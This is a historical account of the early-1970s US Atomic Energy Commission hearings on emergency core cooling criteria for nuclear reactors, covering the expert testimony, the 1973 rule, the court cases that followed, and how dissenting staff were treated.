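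The criteria's weakness was that they depended on the codes. A company met them by producing an acceptable calculation, but three weeks before they were issued Rosen had told the ACRS subcommittee that people who knew the calculations did not believe them. The required assumptions corrected for the error that the semiscale tests had exposed but could not correct for undiscovered errors, and the tests that might find those were late or had lost their funding. Price nevertheless told reporters on 19 June that he was "confident" the criteria would ensure that emergency cooling worked adequately. Shaw said that some people had "taken a little bit of data and made a big thing out of it".

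The criteria did not end the dispute. In July 1971 the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group formed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969 to oppose the misuse of technology in war, published a report saying that emergency cooling was "likely to fail" in a loss-of-coolant accident. The tests did not support so strong a claim, but the report was the first account of the problem that ordinary readers could follow, and two television networks covered it on the evening of its release. In October the group published a critique of the criteria. Some members of Hanauer's task force and scientists at Oak Ridge privately agreed with several of its objections.

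On 30 November the AEC announced that a public hearing on the criteria would open in January 1972. In December the licensing board for Indian Point 2 said that, given the uncertainties about emergency cooling and the criteria, it did not have enough information to grant the plant an operating licence.

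## The emergency cooling hearings, 1972–1973

The AEC had issued the Interim Criteria partly so that licensing boards would stop asking whether emergency cooling worked. By late 1971 intervenors were raising the question anyway at the Pilgrim, Point Beach, Shoreham and Indian Point plants. The AEC moved the dispute into one national hearing, which ran from January 1972 to July 1973. Some of the most damaging criticism there came from the AEC's own staff and laboratories.

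### How the hearing came about

The Union of Concerned Scientists took up emergency cooling almost by accident. In the spring of 1971 Daniel Ford, who had earned an economics degree at Harvard the year before, was studying the costs of different ways of generating electricity. He noticed that the AEC had given the public thirty days to request a hearing on the Pilgrim plant at Plymouth, Massachusetts. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, which is the fullest account of the hearings and is sympathetic to the critics, describes how Ford persuaded the Union to join him. Ford and the Union filed their petition hours before the deadline. They learned of the semiscale tests only later, from a Chicago group opposing plants around Lake Michigan.

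Henry Kendall, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became the Union's main technical expert. He later admitted that he was unsure of basic differences between the two main types of reactor when the group published its first report in July 1971. He knew the physics better than the engineering, but he and his colleagues learned quickly. In their October critique they argued that 2,300°F was too hot, that the codes were "highly inadequate", and that the AEC had wrongly assumed the fuel would keep its shape. In November Kendall, Ford and the physicist James MacKenzie visited Oak Ridge and were surprised to find that its scientists largely agreed with them. Donald Trauger, the laboratory's associate director, reported to Milton Shaw that the visitors were "well educated and dedicated" and knew the published literature thoroughly.

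The Union made little headway at Pilgrim, where the licensing board rejected 17 of its 31 safety objections, classed ten as challenges to the AEC's own rules, and granted a hearing on one. The Union waived the other three. At Indian Point 2, where Ford questioned witnesses in November, the board took the objections more seriously and told the AEC in December that it doubted the criteria's technical and legal basis. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* presents the board's doubts as the reason for the national hearing, but the commissioners had already ordered it on 26 November. They were probably reacting to the growing number of challenges at several plants, and the Indian Point board then made the problem more urgent.

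The intervenors also wanted a single hearing, and Myron Cherry, a Chicago lawyer, set out their terms in a letter of 9 December 1971 to Manning Muntzing, who had succeeded Harold Price as director of regulation. The intervenors would stop challenging the criteria in individual licensing cases, pool their requests for documents and share the questioning of witnesses. In return they wanted sworn testimony, cross-examination, the AEC's documents, the power to subpoena witnesses and a decision based on the record. They also asked the AEC to replace the proposed chairman, Nathaniel Goodrich, or to enlarge the panel and add Samuel Jensch, who chaired the Indian Point board. Cherry warned that they might otherwise sue, which he called "a necessary wasted effort".

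### The ground rules

The AEC agreed to cross-examination and to a decision on the record, but not to subpoenas, and it kept Goodrich. In *Assessment of Emergency Core Cooling Systems*, Ford and Kendall (1974) describe the hearing board as made up of AEC employees, but one of its three members, Lawrence Quarles, was an engineering dean at the University of Virginia. Still, the AEC had appointed all three, and its commissioners would make the final decision on the agency's own criteria.

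The participants were the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of utilities, and the Consolidated National Intervenors, a coalition of sixty citizens' groups. The Union supplied the coalition's technical arguments. Kendall had to teach, so Ford did much of the questioning alongside Cherry. Industry lawyers objected that Ford was not qualified, and one board member called him an "instant expert". The board let him continue provisionally because the intervenors said they had nobody better.

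The ACRS refused to send anyone to the hearing. In a letter of 10 January 1972, *ACRS Participation in Rule-Making Hearing*, it told the AEC that the public should receive its advice only as written reports representing a consensus. The AEC let the intervenors submit written questions instead. They sent 86 in September 1972, and the board allowed 15 outright and three with conditions. The consensus rule protected members from pressure to take sides in public, but it also kept the intervenors from questioning individual members who had doubts. Stephen Hanauer, who had led the AEC's task force on emergency cooling, admitted on the stand that the three ACRS members who knew most about the subject had expressed concern about the criteria.

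The intervenors had more success obtaining documents. Goodrich's board at first refused them the AEC's internal memoranda. After the intervenors threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act, the commissioners overruled the board in February 1972 and released most of what Cherry had asked for. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) describes this as a voluntary release of privileged papers. Both accounts may be true, since the AEC might have won a lawsuit over some of the papers. The staff also released early drafts, its consultants' comments and over a hundred pages of notes on its discussions with them. The staff estimated that the participants received more than 50,000 pages.

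The staff argued that the lack of subpoenas did little harm. It had presented thirteen witnesses of its own, five from Oak Ridge and seven from Aerojet Nuclear, which ran the AEC's safety research in Idaho, as well as the two employees who disagreed most strongly with its position. By April 1973 the hearing had taken 122 days, and the intervenors had spent more than fifty of them questioning other parties' witnesses. The AEC was far more open here than it had been about the Brookhaven study or the semiscale tests, but it still decided which experts would appear.

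The commissioners also excluded any discussion of what might cause a loss-of-coolant accident, or how likely one was. The intervenors protested, and the staff answered that the hearing was about whether cooling would work once a pipe had broken, so everyone had to assume that one had. The ruling was sensible, and it also restricted the industry, which could not use its favourite argument, that such accidents were extremely unlikely.

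### Whether the codes could predict cooling

The released papers included a memorandum that Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar had sent to Hanauer's task force on 1 June 1971, eighteen days before the AEC announced the Interim Criteria. Rosen headed the regulatory branch that studied how safety systems performed, and Colmar was his deputy. The task force planned to prescribe corrections to each manufacturer's computer code and license plants based on the results. Rosen and Colmar objected that this plan treated the codes as "definitive". They had concluded from the codes' output that nobody could predict the cooling systems' performance well enough to provide "a clear basis for licensing".

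Rosen and Colmar were blunter on the stand. Rosen submitted an eighty-page critique in which he wrote that margins of safety "once thought to exist do not", while reactors were still getting more powerful. He believed that the AEC was disregarding a large part, probably a majority, of the knowledgeable people available to the regulatory staff. Colmar testified that he had noticed deficiencies in February 1970, months before the semiscale tests, while correcting Westinghouse's misreading of its own computer programs. He called the Interim Criteria "a triumph of hope over reason" and wanted reactors to run at reduced power until there were better experiments.

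Rosen's position was less absolute than it sounds in these quotations. He had also called it an acceptable risk to keep existing reactors running until LOFT produced results. A person could believe both that a bad accident was unlikely and that the AEC's calculations could not show the emergency cooling would work if one happened.

In February 1972 Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge, wrote to James Schlesinger, Glenn Seaborg's successor as AEC chairman, that he too had "a basic distrust of very elaborate calculations of complex situations", especially without full-scale experiments to check them. He pointed out that the country had paid for full-scale tests of nuclear weapons. He was also troubled that the AEC had not involved its laboratories closely in writing the criteria.

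Norman Lauben had worked in Rosen's department and belonged to the task force that wrote the Interim Criteria. When Cherry asked whether any task force member present could not personally support the official testimony, Lauben reluctantly raised his hand. He explained that if one variable in the calculations were only 20 per cent lower, cooling systems that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Other witnesses said that 20 per cent was within the uncertainty of measurement.

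A simplified example shows how so small an error could matter. The heat that each square inch of cladding gives up to steam is roughly

heat removed = h × (cladding temperature − steam temperature),

where h, the heat transfer coefficient, measures how well the steam carries heat away. Suppose the cladding is at 2,300°F and the steam at 300°F, a difference of 2,000°F. If the true value of h is 20 per cent lower than the code assumes, the difference must rise to 2,000 ÷ 0.8 = 2,500°F to remove the same heat, which puts the cladding at 2,800°F. That is above even the 2,700°F at which the manufacturers said cladding would begin to fail. A real accident would never settle into such a steady balance, and the reaction between hot zirconium and steam would add more heat.

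Hanauer, the AEC's chief witness, disagreed with Lauben and thought the criteria were cautious enough. But when Cherry asked which of them understood that part of the problem better, Hanauer replied, "I think Mr. Lauben does." He did not concede that the criteria were unsafe.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) gave written answers under oath in October 1972. These are more useful than the courtroom exchanges because they separate what was known from what the committee believed. The committee listed thirteen representative items in the approved calculations that nobody had proved to be conservative, that is, to err on the side of safety (ACRS, 1972). These items included the heat stored in the fuel, the flow of water through the break and the rate at which emergency water would refill the core. The committee agreed that nobody had measured how conservative the calculations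 were overall, and that the uncertainty in a result could not be computed if the uncertainties in the inputs were unknown. It still believed that careful use of the criteria gave "reasonable assurance" that current reactors could run without undue risk.

### Swollen and brittle fuel rods

The second dispute was whether swollen rods would block the flow of water. Kendall had calculated from Oak Ridge's data that about 85 per cent of the rods were "candidates" for blocking 70 to 100 per cent of the channels around them. Trauger told Shaw that Kendall was using the data properly, within the limits of its accuracy.

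Fuel in a pressurised-water reactor may still be cooled when a channel is blocked, because the channels are open to one another and water can flow sideways around the obstruction. Experimenters had simulated blockages with metal plates, but the ACRS did not accept these tests as definitive because they did not establish how a real core would deform or where the water would go. The approved calculations for pressurised-water reactors assumed that the hottest channel received 80 per cent of the average flow during the blowdown. The committee called this number arbitrary and said the true figure might be higher or lower.

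The third dispute was about when cladding became brittle, and in particular about the lack of a time limit in the Interim Criteria. The intervenors entered into the record a December 1971 letter in which William Cottrell and his Oak Ridge colleagues told Muntzing they were "not certain" the criteria would provide the assurance the AEC claimed. The experts did not all agree on a better limit, but the ACRS recommended that the AEC consider one that accounted for time as well as temperature.

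The best-known testimony on the fuel came from Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose experiments the AEC had stopped funding in June 1971. His written statement was mild, but under questioning he said that many colleagues in the AEC and its laboratories shared his concerns about the Interim Criteria. When asked to support this, he read a list of twenty-eight names into the record. He said he had spoken with each of them more than once, and that their reservations were "shared too generally for me to pass off".

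The list made it hard for the AEC to dismiss Rosen and Colmar as isolated. But it was one person's report of varied reservations, not a vote to shut reactors down.

### Heat during the blowdown, and Milton Shaw's testimony

The fourth dispute concerned the first seconds of the accident, while the original cooling water was escaping. At full power the centre of a fuel pellet is at about 4,000°F and the cladding at about 600°F. When the flow fails, heat stored in the pellets spreads outwards to the cladding. The escaping mixture of steam and water carries some of this heat away, and the more it removes, the cooler the cladding is when emergency water arrives. A computer code that overestimates this early cooling will underestimate later temperatures.

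The codes calculated cooling with correlations, which are formulas that engineers fit to experimental data. Some came from steady-state experiments, in which flow and temperature hardly changed, but in a blowdown both change within seconds. The ACRS agreed that using steady-state correlations for a blowdown was "not necessarily conservative", though it thought engineers could generally apply them in a way that gave conservative results.

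Shaw, who controlled the AEC's safety research, had testified in writing that this early heat transfer was one of the main areas where the criteria were conservative. In April 1972 Ford asked him about the Groeneveld correlation, the formula the criteria used. Shaw could not say whether it was a steady-state correlation, or recall whether he had read the AEC report the criteria cited for it. He maintained that he had written his testimony himself, but could not name any document he had consulted. He said he had relied on his more than twenty years in the business.

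Ford then asked for the basic source of data on heat transfer during reflooding, the later stage when emergency water rises through the core. Shaw called this a detail and did not name the source, which was FLECHT, a series of heat transfer tests on bundles of simulated fuel rods. When reminded of the name, he thought he had started the programme himself. Ford asked how he could explain the lapse. The AEC's lawyer objected, and Goodrich upheld the objection "much as I would like to hear the answer", to laughter. The trade newsletter *Nucleonics Week* reported that the intervenors had "verbally floored" Shaw.

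Shaw had sworn to a personal judgement that contradicted the specialists in Tennessee and Idaho, and he could not explain its basis. His poor memory did not make the formula wrong, and a division head need not remember every correlation. The day before, Idaho's safety manager had testified that Shaw's division had made his laboratory remove discussion of what the semiscale tests meant for real cooling systems. According to *Nucleonics Week*, Schlesinger was upset to find the scientific basis of the criteria in doubt after his staff had assured him it was sound.

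### Kendall and Ford on the stand

In August 1972, the industry got its turn to question critics Kendall and Ford about their roughly 300 pages of written testimony. One AEC employee invited a *New York Times* reporter to watch Kendall's expected defeat. The board allowed Ford to answer questions only about the parts he had written, so Kendall made most of the technical argument. He was questioned for nearly two weeks and lost fifteen pounds but, according to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, suffered no serious setback.

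Westinghouse went last. Its lawyer, Barton Cowan, said he would test Kendall's expertise in twenty-four technical disciplines, but got no further than the first two, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics. He later asked whether there was any area of emergency cooling "where anybody knows more than you two fellows". Ford answered that he and Kendall would readily defer to the engineers who had spent their careers on the subject. Kendall said the difficulty with the Oak Ridge experts was "that they are not heard", not that they lacked knowledge. He and Ford could speak more freely because they did not depend on the AEC for their jobs.

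This accurately described the Union's contribution. The Union ran no experiments, and its strongest evidence came from AEC reports, AEC memoranda and AEC-funded scientists. It made that evidence public and kept asking questions, which took money as well as time. By the time the chapter was written, Ford and Kendall had spent about $200,000 from environmental groups and their own fundraising.

### The case for the criteria

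The regulatory staff argued that engineers could make up for gaps in knowledge with pessimistic assumptions, and did not claim that its codes could predict an accident exactly. They assumed that a pipe broke completely, that the first emergency water was lost and, as Walker notes, that all the fuel rods became equally hot, although many would be cooler in a real core. The staff reasoned that if enough assumptions were harsher than reality, a plant that passed the calculation would be safe even if the calculation was wrong in detail. The staff expected to revise its rules as new experiments came in.

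In closing statements in early 1973, the reactor manufacturers Westinghouse, Babcock and Wilcox, and Combustion Engineering argued that the Interim Criteria were too conservative and that the AEC should relax them. General Electric, another manufacturer, was willing to accept the criteria as they stood but opposed anything stricter. Kendall and Ford argued that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all.

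The staff's method is normal engineering practice, and most of the experts were willing to rely on it for the time being. Its pessimistic assumptions about the pipe break might outweigh its optimistic ones about heat transfer, but, as the ACRS had pointed out, nobody had measured either effect well enough to prove it. The manufacturers' request to weaken the criteria was harder to justify from this record, because it meant giving up known margins while the size of the errors was still unknown.

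Working independently at the California Institute of Technology, Finlayson (1975) reviewed the testimony in *Assessment of emergency core cooling system effectiveness*. He concluded that the rate at which water refilled the core was especially important to settling the dispute. He recommended more large-scale tests and more conservative criteria, particularly a minimum for that rate or for the heat transfer it produced. His recommendations were closer to the laboratory scientists' position than to the manufacturers' or the Union's.

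### The rule of December 1973

The staff proposed changes in October 1972 and refined them in its closing statement in April 1973. The commissioners largely adopted them on 28 December 1973. The table compares the main requirements.

| | Interim Criteria, 1971 | Final rule, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cladding temperature | 2,300°F (1,260°C) | 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) |
| Oxidation at any one spot | No separate limit | At most 17 per cent of the cladding's thickness |
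| Reaction across the whole core | At most 1 per cent of the cladding | Hydrogen at most 1 per cent of what all the cladding around the fuel could produce |
| Core shape and long-term cooling | Core must stay coolable; cooling must continue | Much the same |
| Swelling and bursting of rods | No explicit calculation | Companies must calculate the effects |
| Flow to the hottest fuel during blowdown, pressurised-water reactors | 80 per cent of the average | Companies must calculate it |

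The oxidation limit restricted time as well as temperature, because cladding keeps oxidising for as long as it stays hot in steam. The older 1 per cent limit could not protect individual rods because it applied to the whole core. If steam had oxidised half the thickness of 2 per cent of the cladding, the total would have been only 1 per cent, but those rods would have been badly weakened. A later Idaho National Laboratory study, *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis*, explains that the temperature and oxidation limits were proxies for the real aim of keeping the core in a shape that water could cool. *The History of LOCA Embrittlement Criteria* (Hache and Chung, 2001) returned to the hearing record almost three decades later because engineers needed to understand these limits before judging newer kinds of cladding.

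Kendall had called the staff's proposed changes largely "cosmetic". He meant that even with better limits, no one would know whether emergency cooling would work in a full-size reactor. The staff conceded that the combined limit on temperature and oxidation was the only significant change to the acceptance criteria, as distinct from the calculations. It guessed that some plants might have to cut their power by as much as 20 per cent until they improved their cooling systems, but others doubted that any plant would have to.

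Kendall was right that the AEC still relied on codes that had not been fully tested. But "cosmetic" is too dismissive, because the oxidation limit and the required calculation of swelling dealt with problems that Oak Ridge's experiments had raised. The AEC also tightened its rule even though three of the four manufacturers wanted it loosened. The dissenters did not persuade the AEC to stop licensing or wait for LOFT, but they helped correct specific faults.

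The rule took effect on 28 January 1974 and gave companies six months to show that they complied, with extensions for good cause. The staff had proposed four months. The ACRS did not finish its review of the manufacturers' new calculations until that November, as it recorded in *Report on Evaluation Models for Commission Criteria for Emergency Core Cooling Systems* (1974).

### Licences and lawsuits

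The AEC kept licensing plants throughout the hearings. In autumn 1972 it told its licensing boards to disregard the emergency cooling dispute and proceed with seventeen new plants, which it said were safe enough and badly needed. The intervenors felt betrayed. Kendall concluded that the AEC had used the national hearing mainly to keep the issue out of individual licensing cases while the plants came into service.

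The AEC had warned in a January 1972 notice that the hearing would not hold up pending licence cases. But the arrangement greatly favoured the AEC, because intervenors could not contest the criteria at a particular plant while the national hearing was considering them, and the plant could start up before that hearing ended. Pilgrim received its operating licence on 15 September 1972, three weeks after Ford and Kendall testified.

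The Union sued over Pilgrim and lost. McGowan (1974) wrote for the federal appeals court in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* that critics could impose a moratorium on their own if they could stop every licence by challenging a rule. He said the court would have had to think hard about the licence if the Union had shown substantial evidence against the criteria, but he found that it had not. The Union had cited the Oak Ridge letter on embrittlement, but McGowan noted that the experts at the hearing disagreed about it. He reasoned that scientists would rarely be unanimous and that requiring unanimity would leave the AEC no discretion.

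Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, and Friends of the Earth brought a broader challenge in 1973, asking a federal court to stop twenty plants that the AEC had licensed under the Interim Criteria. According to the Environmental Law Reporter (1973), they argued that meeting the criteria was not the "definitive finding of safety" that the law required. The judge dismissed the case because they had not first asked the AEC to act. When they did, the AEC refused, saying that "we do not live in a risk-less society" and that the law required only reasonable assurance of safety. It added that none of the experts Nader and Friends of the Earth relied on supported such drastic relief.

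The same appeals court upheld the refusal in May 1975. Robinson (1975), in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that Nader and Friends of the Earth could not use this case to reopen the criteria because they had not taken part in the hearings on them. Cherry, one of their lawyers, had questioned witnesses at those hearings for the intervenors. Robinson also relied on expert opinion, noting that the vast majority of witnesses thought the Interim Criteria gave reasonable assurance of safety for the time being.

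That was a fair reason for refusing an emergency shutdown, but Robinson exaggerated when he wrote that the ACRS had given the criteria "unqualified support". The committee had endorsed them only for interim use, and had listed under oath thirteen items that nobody had yet proved to be conservative.

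## What happened to staff who disagreed, 1969–1974

Most of the experts who criticised the Interim Criteria at the hearings worked for the AEC or its contractors. Several changed jobs within about two years. There is good evidence, some of it sworn, that the AEC edited laboratory reports for reasons other than accuracy. The evidence that anyone punished individual critics is patchier. Much of it comes from *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, which favours the critics, and in some cases the timing is almost the only evidence of reprisal.

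### Gofman and Tamplin

The best-known dissenters before the emergency cooling dispute were John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin. They worked at Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory that the University of California ran for the AEC. From 1969 they argued in articles, books and testimony that the small amounts of radioactivity released by reactors in normal operation would cause cancer and genetic damage. Because their argument did not involve accidents, it did not depend on whether emergency cooling worked.

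People easily confuse the two disputes because opponents of nuclear plants raised both at licensing hearings. According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, citizens' groups argued about routine releases partly because they lacked a respectable technical basis for their fear of a catastrophe until the semiscale tests provided one.

Gofman and Tamplin proposed cutting the radiation permitted from nuclear plants by at least 90 per cent. The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up* reported that this earned them "the wrath of their bosses" and the worship of environmentalists. In June 1971 the AEC itself proposed stricter limits on releases. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* finds the two men's books "slightly hysterical" in tone but basically correct on the facts.

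The bosses' anger at staff who disagreed does not by itself show that anyone punished them. The new limits do not rule it out, since the AEC could have moved towards their position and still treated them badly.

### Rosen and Colmar

Early in January 1972, the month the emergency cooling hearings opened, the AEC removed Morris Rosen as a branch head on the regulatory staff and made him technical adviser to the director of reactor licensing. His deputy, Robert Colmar, who had joined him in objecting to the planned criteria the previous June, then asked for a transfer.

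Rosen said of the change that he had to "consider it as a promotion", but added, "Of course, I am off ECCS", apart from a general overview. He also said that "if it happened very often in an organization, you'd have to wonder". He later left the AEC.

The timing looks bad because the AEC had moved Rosen, its most outspoken internal critic of the criteria, away from the subject just as a public hearing on them was beginning. But the move cannot have been a punishment for his testimony, which he had not yet given. His superiors had also known his views for months. He had been frank about the codes at the ACRS meeting in Chicago in May 1971, with Stephen Hanauer present, and the ACRS minutes record that the regulatory staff disagreed about how much of a crisis there was. The move may also have been part of a wider reshuffle, since Manning Muntzing, the new director of regulation, changed the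 title of Hanauer's post and gave him a small staff.

The AEC's regulatory staff put Rosen and Colmar on the stand, where both men attacked the criteria more sharply than they had in their memorandum, so the AEC did not silence them. Rosen was probably sidelined rather than punished, but his transfer took a specialist off emergency cooling while the AEC was reconsidering its rule on the subject.

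Colmar's case is weaker evidence of reprisal. He may have left because he felt he had no future in the branch, or because he did not want to stay there without Rosen.

### How the AEC edited the Idaho reports

Curtis Haire managed nuclear safety research for Aerojet Nuclear, the contractor at the AEC's Idaho testing station. On 4 April 1972 he testified that his laboratory had to send its safety reports to Milton Shaw's reactor development division for review before publication. Because of this review, Aerojet had removed almost all discussion of what the semiscale tests meant for real emergency cooling systems.

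Shaw took the stand the next day, and the intervenors' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked him whether the Idaho reports were being censored. Shaw said yes, "in the sense I think you are using it". He defended the practice as "a basic requirement" and said that people who worked for the AEC should put factual information in their reports and not speculate.

As a general rule this was reasonable. The semiscale model was so unlike a power station that any statement about real plants would have been partly guesswork, and a sponsor may ask its researchers to keep guesses out of a technical report. The editing also did not conceal the measurements, since the AEC and its regulatory staff knew that the water had missed the core.

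Haire returned to the stand the day after Shaw and gave a different explanation. Cherry asked him whether the division was disagreeing with the laboratory's technical judgement or inhibiting "a free and open discussion" of its views on safety. Haire said it was inhibiting discussion. He believed the division wanted to avoid the "problem or burden" of answering questions from the public about nuclear safety. When Cherry asked why he believed this, Haire said that Andrew Pressesky, Shaw's deputy for reactor safety, had told him so "in substance".

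Haire was reporting someone else's words, and his "in substance" leaves room for misunderstanding. But he was under oath, and he had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing the division that paid for his laboratory's work. His account is also compatible with Shaw's. The division could have had a genuine rule against speculation and applied it most eagerly where speculation would raise awkward questions. Either way, readers of the reports got the measurements without the opinion of the people who understood the apparatus best. Those readers included outside scientists and citizens' groups, who could not ask the Idaho staff directly.

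### The customer

Haire later lost his position as safety manager and was put in charge of "program development". By early September 1972, five months after his testimony, *Nucleonics Week* had published a denial that the move was a reprisal.

According to *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission*, the president of Aerojet Nuclear had already warned that if an employee's comments should "sour his relationship with the customer", meaning the AEC, the company could not guarantee that he would keep the same position for long, though it would make every effort to find him "a suitable opening". Haire's case is the strongest of those at the laboratories and in the regulatory staff, because he lost his position after criticising the AEC in public, as his employer had warned might happen. However, no document or witness shows that Shaw's division asked for his removal.

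The division may not have needed to ask, because a contractor's managers could work out that displeasing the AEC might mean a smaller budget. By Walker's figures, contractors employed about 125,000 people on AEC work in 1969, while the agency itself employed about 7,200. Budgets could change quickly. Pressesky's figures in the ACRS minutes of May 1971 show that funding for the work under George Brockett, who had explained steam binding to the committee that month, was due to fall from $3.7 million to $2.9 million in the next financial year, before any supplement. Nothing suggests that this was a punishment, since the AEC was cutting other safety work too and was seeking more money. But researchers in Idaho had seen colleagues lose their jobs, and they would have known who decided the next year's budget.

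*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* cites an unnamed member of the laboratory director's staff at Oak Ridge, who said that a similar rule about employees who displeased the AEC applied there at Shaw's insistence. The director, Alvin Weinberg, could protect people out of favour only by moving them to a part of the laboratory Shaw did not control. This account, from December 1971, comes from a single anonymous source and should carry less weight than Haire's testimony. If it is accurate, even a sympathetic director had to take critics off reactor work to keep them employed.

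### Cottrell's letter and Weinberg's departure

William Cottrell and his Oak Ridge colleagues wrote to Muntzing about their doubts over the Interim Criteria. Shortly afterward, in December 1971, one of Cottrell's superiors at the laboratory telephoned AEC headquarters and asked for the letter back, saying it was only a "draft". Cottrell later testified that it was not a draft and that it represented the views of a number of Oak Ridge's safety experts.

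The attempt failed because the intervenors obtained the letter and put it in the hearing record. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission* reports no penalty for Cottrell. The telephone call came from the laboratory, and there is no evidence that anyone at the AEC had complained about the letter first. A nervous manager was probably trying to avoid trouble with the agency that funded the laboratory. If headquarters had returned the letter as requested, the AEC would have lost a clear written warning from its own specialists.

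Weinberg's experience is harder to interpret. James Schlesinger, the AEC's chairman, telephoned him in Florida and asked him to make clear to Oak Ridge's witnesses that they should present their views "fully and without reservation". Weinberg replied in his letter of 9 February 1972, which criticised how the AEC had drawn up the criteria. He wrote that he had passed the request on to Cottrell, Philip Rittenhouse, Donald Trauger and others, and that they would testify honestly even where they disagreed with the criteria. Rittenhouse read out his list of names a month later.

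Weinberg stopped being director in 1973, and people have often attributed his departure to his views on reactor safety. The letter is poor evidence for this, because Schlesinger had invited him to be candid. Weinberg's long quarrel with Shaw is a more plausible cause. In May 1972 Howard Baker, a senator from Tennessee and an old friend of Weinberg's, tried to persuade the Joint Committee to take safety research away from Shaw's division. Baker admitted that he had consulted people at Oak Ridge but denied that the idea was Weinberg's. Schlesinger and the senior members of the committee supported Shaw. Weinberg therefore had powerful opponents by mid-1972, but that does not establish who wanted him to leave or whether safety was the reason.

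### Hints for witnesses

During the hearings, one of the AEC's lawyers accidentally gave Daniel Ford a sheet headed "Hints At Being a Witness". Hint number 10 was "Never disagree with established policy."

The AEC had called this hearing to find out whether its established policy on emergency cooling was sound. Although lawyers routinely prepare witnesses to give consistent testimony, a witness who followed hint 10 could not have helped the AEC find this out. The hint also contradicted what Schlesinger had asked of Oak Ridge's scientists. It is unclear how many witnesses received the sheet or took it seriously. At least one witness, Norman Lauben, admitted in front of his superiors that he could not support the official testimony.

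Other employees preferred not to be identified. The intervenors kept receiving letters, reports and memoranda that the AEC had not released, many of them mailed in unmarked envelopes. "The AEC leaks like a sieve," Cherry said. The unmarked envelopes suggest that the senders thought they would suffer for speaking openly, though they do not prove that the senders would have.

### Hanauer's memorandum on containments

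Hanauer defended the Interim Criteria at the hearings as the AEC's chief witness. In September 1972, while the hearings were still going on, he privately proposed that the AEC stop approving a class of containment buildings.

A conventional "dry" containment is large and strong enough to hold all the steam from a broken pipe. A pressure-suppression containment can be smaller and weaker because it condenses the steam. General Electric's three designs forced the steam through a pool of water, and Westinghouse's passed it over ice. Hanauer had been studying the weaknesses of the General Electric type for some time. On 17 November 1971, he sent three senior colleagues a note with a draft review of "bypass", in which steam reaches the far side of the building without going through the water (Hanauer, 1971). He complained that few people had attended the meeting on it and that they had not fully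 discussed one of the decisions.

Hanauer (1972), in *Pressure-Suppression Containments*, a memorandum of 20 September, went much further. He recommended that the AEC discourage any further use of these containments and refuse construction permits for applications filed after a certain date, perhaps two years after it adopted the policy. The covering note was casual: "Here is an idea to kick around." His main reasons were:

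- **Steam.** The system had to condense steam as fast as the accident produced it. Any excess would raise the pressure in a building that was not designed to withstand it.
- **Old tests.** The staff had just re-examined General Electric's ten-year-old experiments and concluded that the company had used data from tests that did not apply to accident conditions. The AEC had accepted this interpretation for years.
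- **Valves.** In all but the newest General Electric design, a single relief valve stuck open between the two parts of the building could let enough steam bypass the water or ice to over-pressurise the containment. Inspectors had recently found five such valves stuck partly open at the Quad Cities 2 reactor. The indicators meant to reveal this had not shown it correctly.
- **Testing.** Approved test programmes did not check the strength or the leakage of the barrier between the two parts.
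- **Hydrogen.** Hot cladding reacting with steam would produce as much hydrogen as in a dry containment, but in a smaller space.
- **Access.** The smaller buildings were crowded, which made it harder to inspect and test the reactor's equipment.

A simple example shows why the hydrogen was important. Hydrogen can burn in air once it makes up about 4 per cent of the mixture. Suppose that an accident puts 2 parts of hydrogen into a large building with 98 parts of air. The mixture is 2 per cent hydrogen and will not burn. A building one-fifth the size, at the same temperature and starting pressure, holds only 19.6 parts of air, so the same hydrogen makes up

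2 ÷ (2 + 19.6) ≈ 9 per cent,

which is well above the limit. Hanauer wrote that in General Electric's two smaller designs the hydrogen the AEC assumed for an accident would form an explosive mixture immediately. Operators had to replace the air with a gas that would not support burning. The larger pressure-suppression designs needed powerful mixing systems instead, and these added valves that could fail. In a dry containment, operators would have weeks before they needed to remove the hydrogen.

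Hanauer conceded in the memorandum that the margins for the rate and distribution of steam were "probably adequate" and that the water would catch some radioactive iodine. But he found General Electric's claim of a 30,000-fold reduction "hard to swallow" and wondered why the company did not measure it. He also doubted that these containments were much cheaper once all costs were included, and wanted the AEC to find out.

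### Hendrie's reply

Joseph Hendrie, a physicist on the regulatory staff and a former member of the ACRS, answered five days later in a note to John O'Leary, one of the officials Hanauer had written to. Hendrie (1972) called the proposed ban "an attractive one in some ways" and praised dry containments for their "brute simplicity". He disputed none of Hanauer's technical points. He opposed the ban because everyone in the nuclear field, including the regulatory staff and the ACRS, had accepted pressure suppression. Abandoning such a "hallowed policy" at that moment, he wrote, "could well be the end of nuclear power". A ban would cast doubt on plants already licensed, might make those under review impossible to license, and would create "more turmoil than I can stand thinking about".

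Part of Hendrie's objection was sound. Hanauer wanted to ban only future designs, so the AEC would have had to explain why existing plants could keep running with a type of containment it considered too unsafe for new ones. But the difficulty of explaining this was also a reason to investigate the existing plants. Hendrie was supposed to judge safety, while other people in the agency were responsible for the future of nuclear power. His reply shows how far the AEC's duty to promote nuclear power had influenced staff who were meant to be separate from that work.

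The last phrase reads like a tired joke, and Hendrie later defended other notes he wrote while on the regulatory staff along similar lines. In an August 1980 letter to Senator Gary Hart, he said that his internal papers from 1972–74 were often cryptic, sometimes attempts at "wry humor" and occasionally bad-tempered, and that they left out background the recipients already knew. This may excuse the tone of his reply to O'Leary, but the reply still gave no technical answer.

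The AEC did not adopt the ban, and neither man's career suffered. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Deposition of Stephen H. Hanauer* (1979), Hanauer remained a senior technical adviser at the AEC and then at its successor, the NRC, until 1978. By September 1979 he was directing the NRC's programme on unresolved safety issues. Hendrie became chairman of the NRC in 1977.

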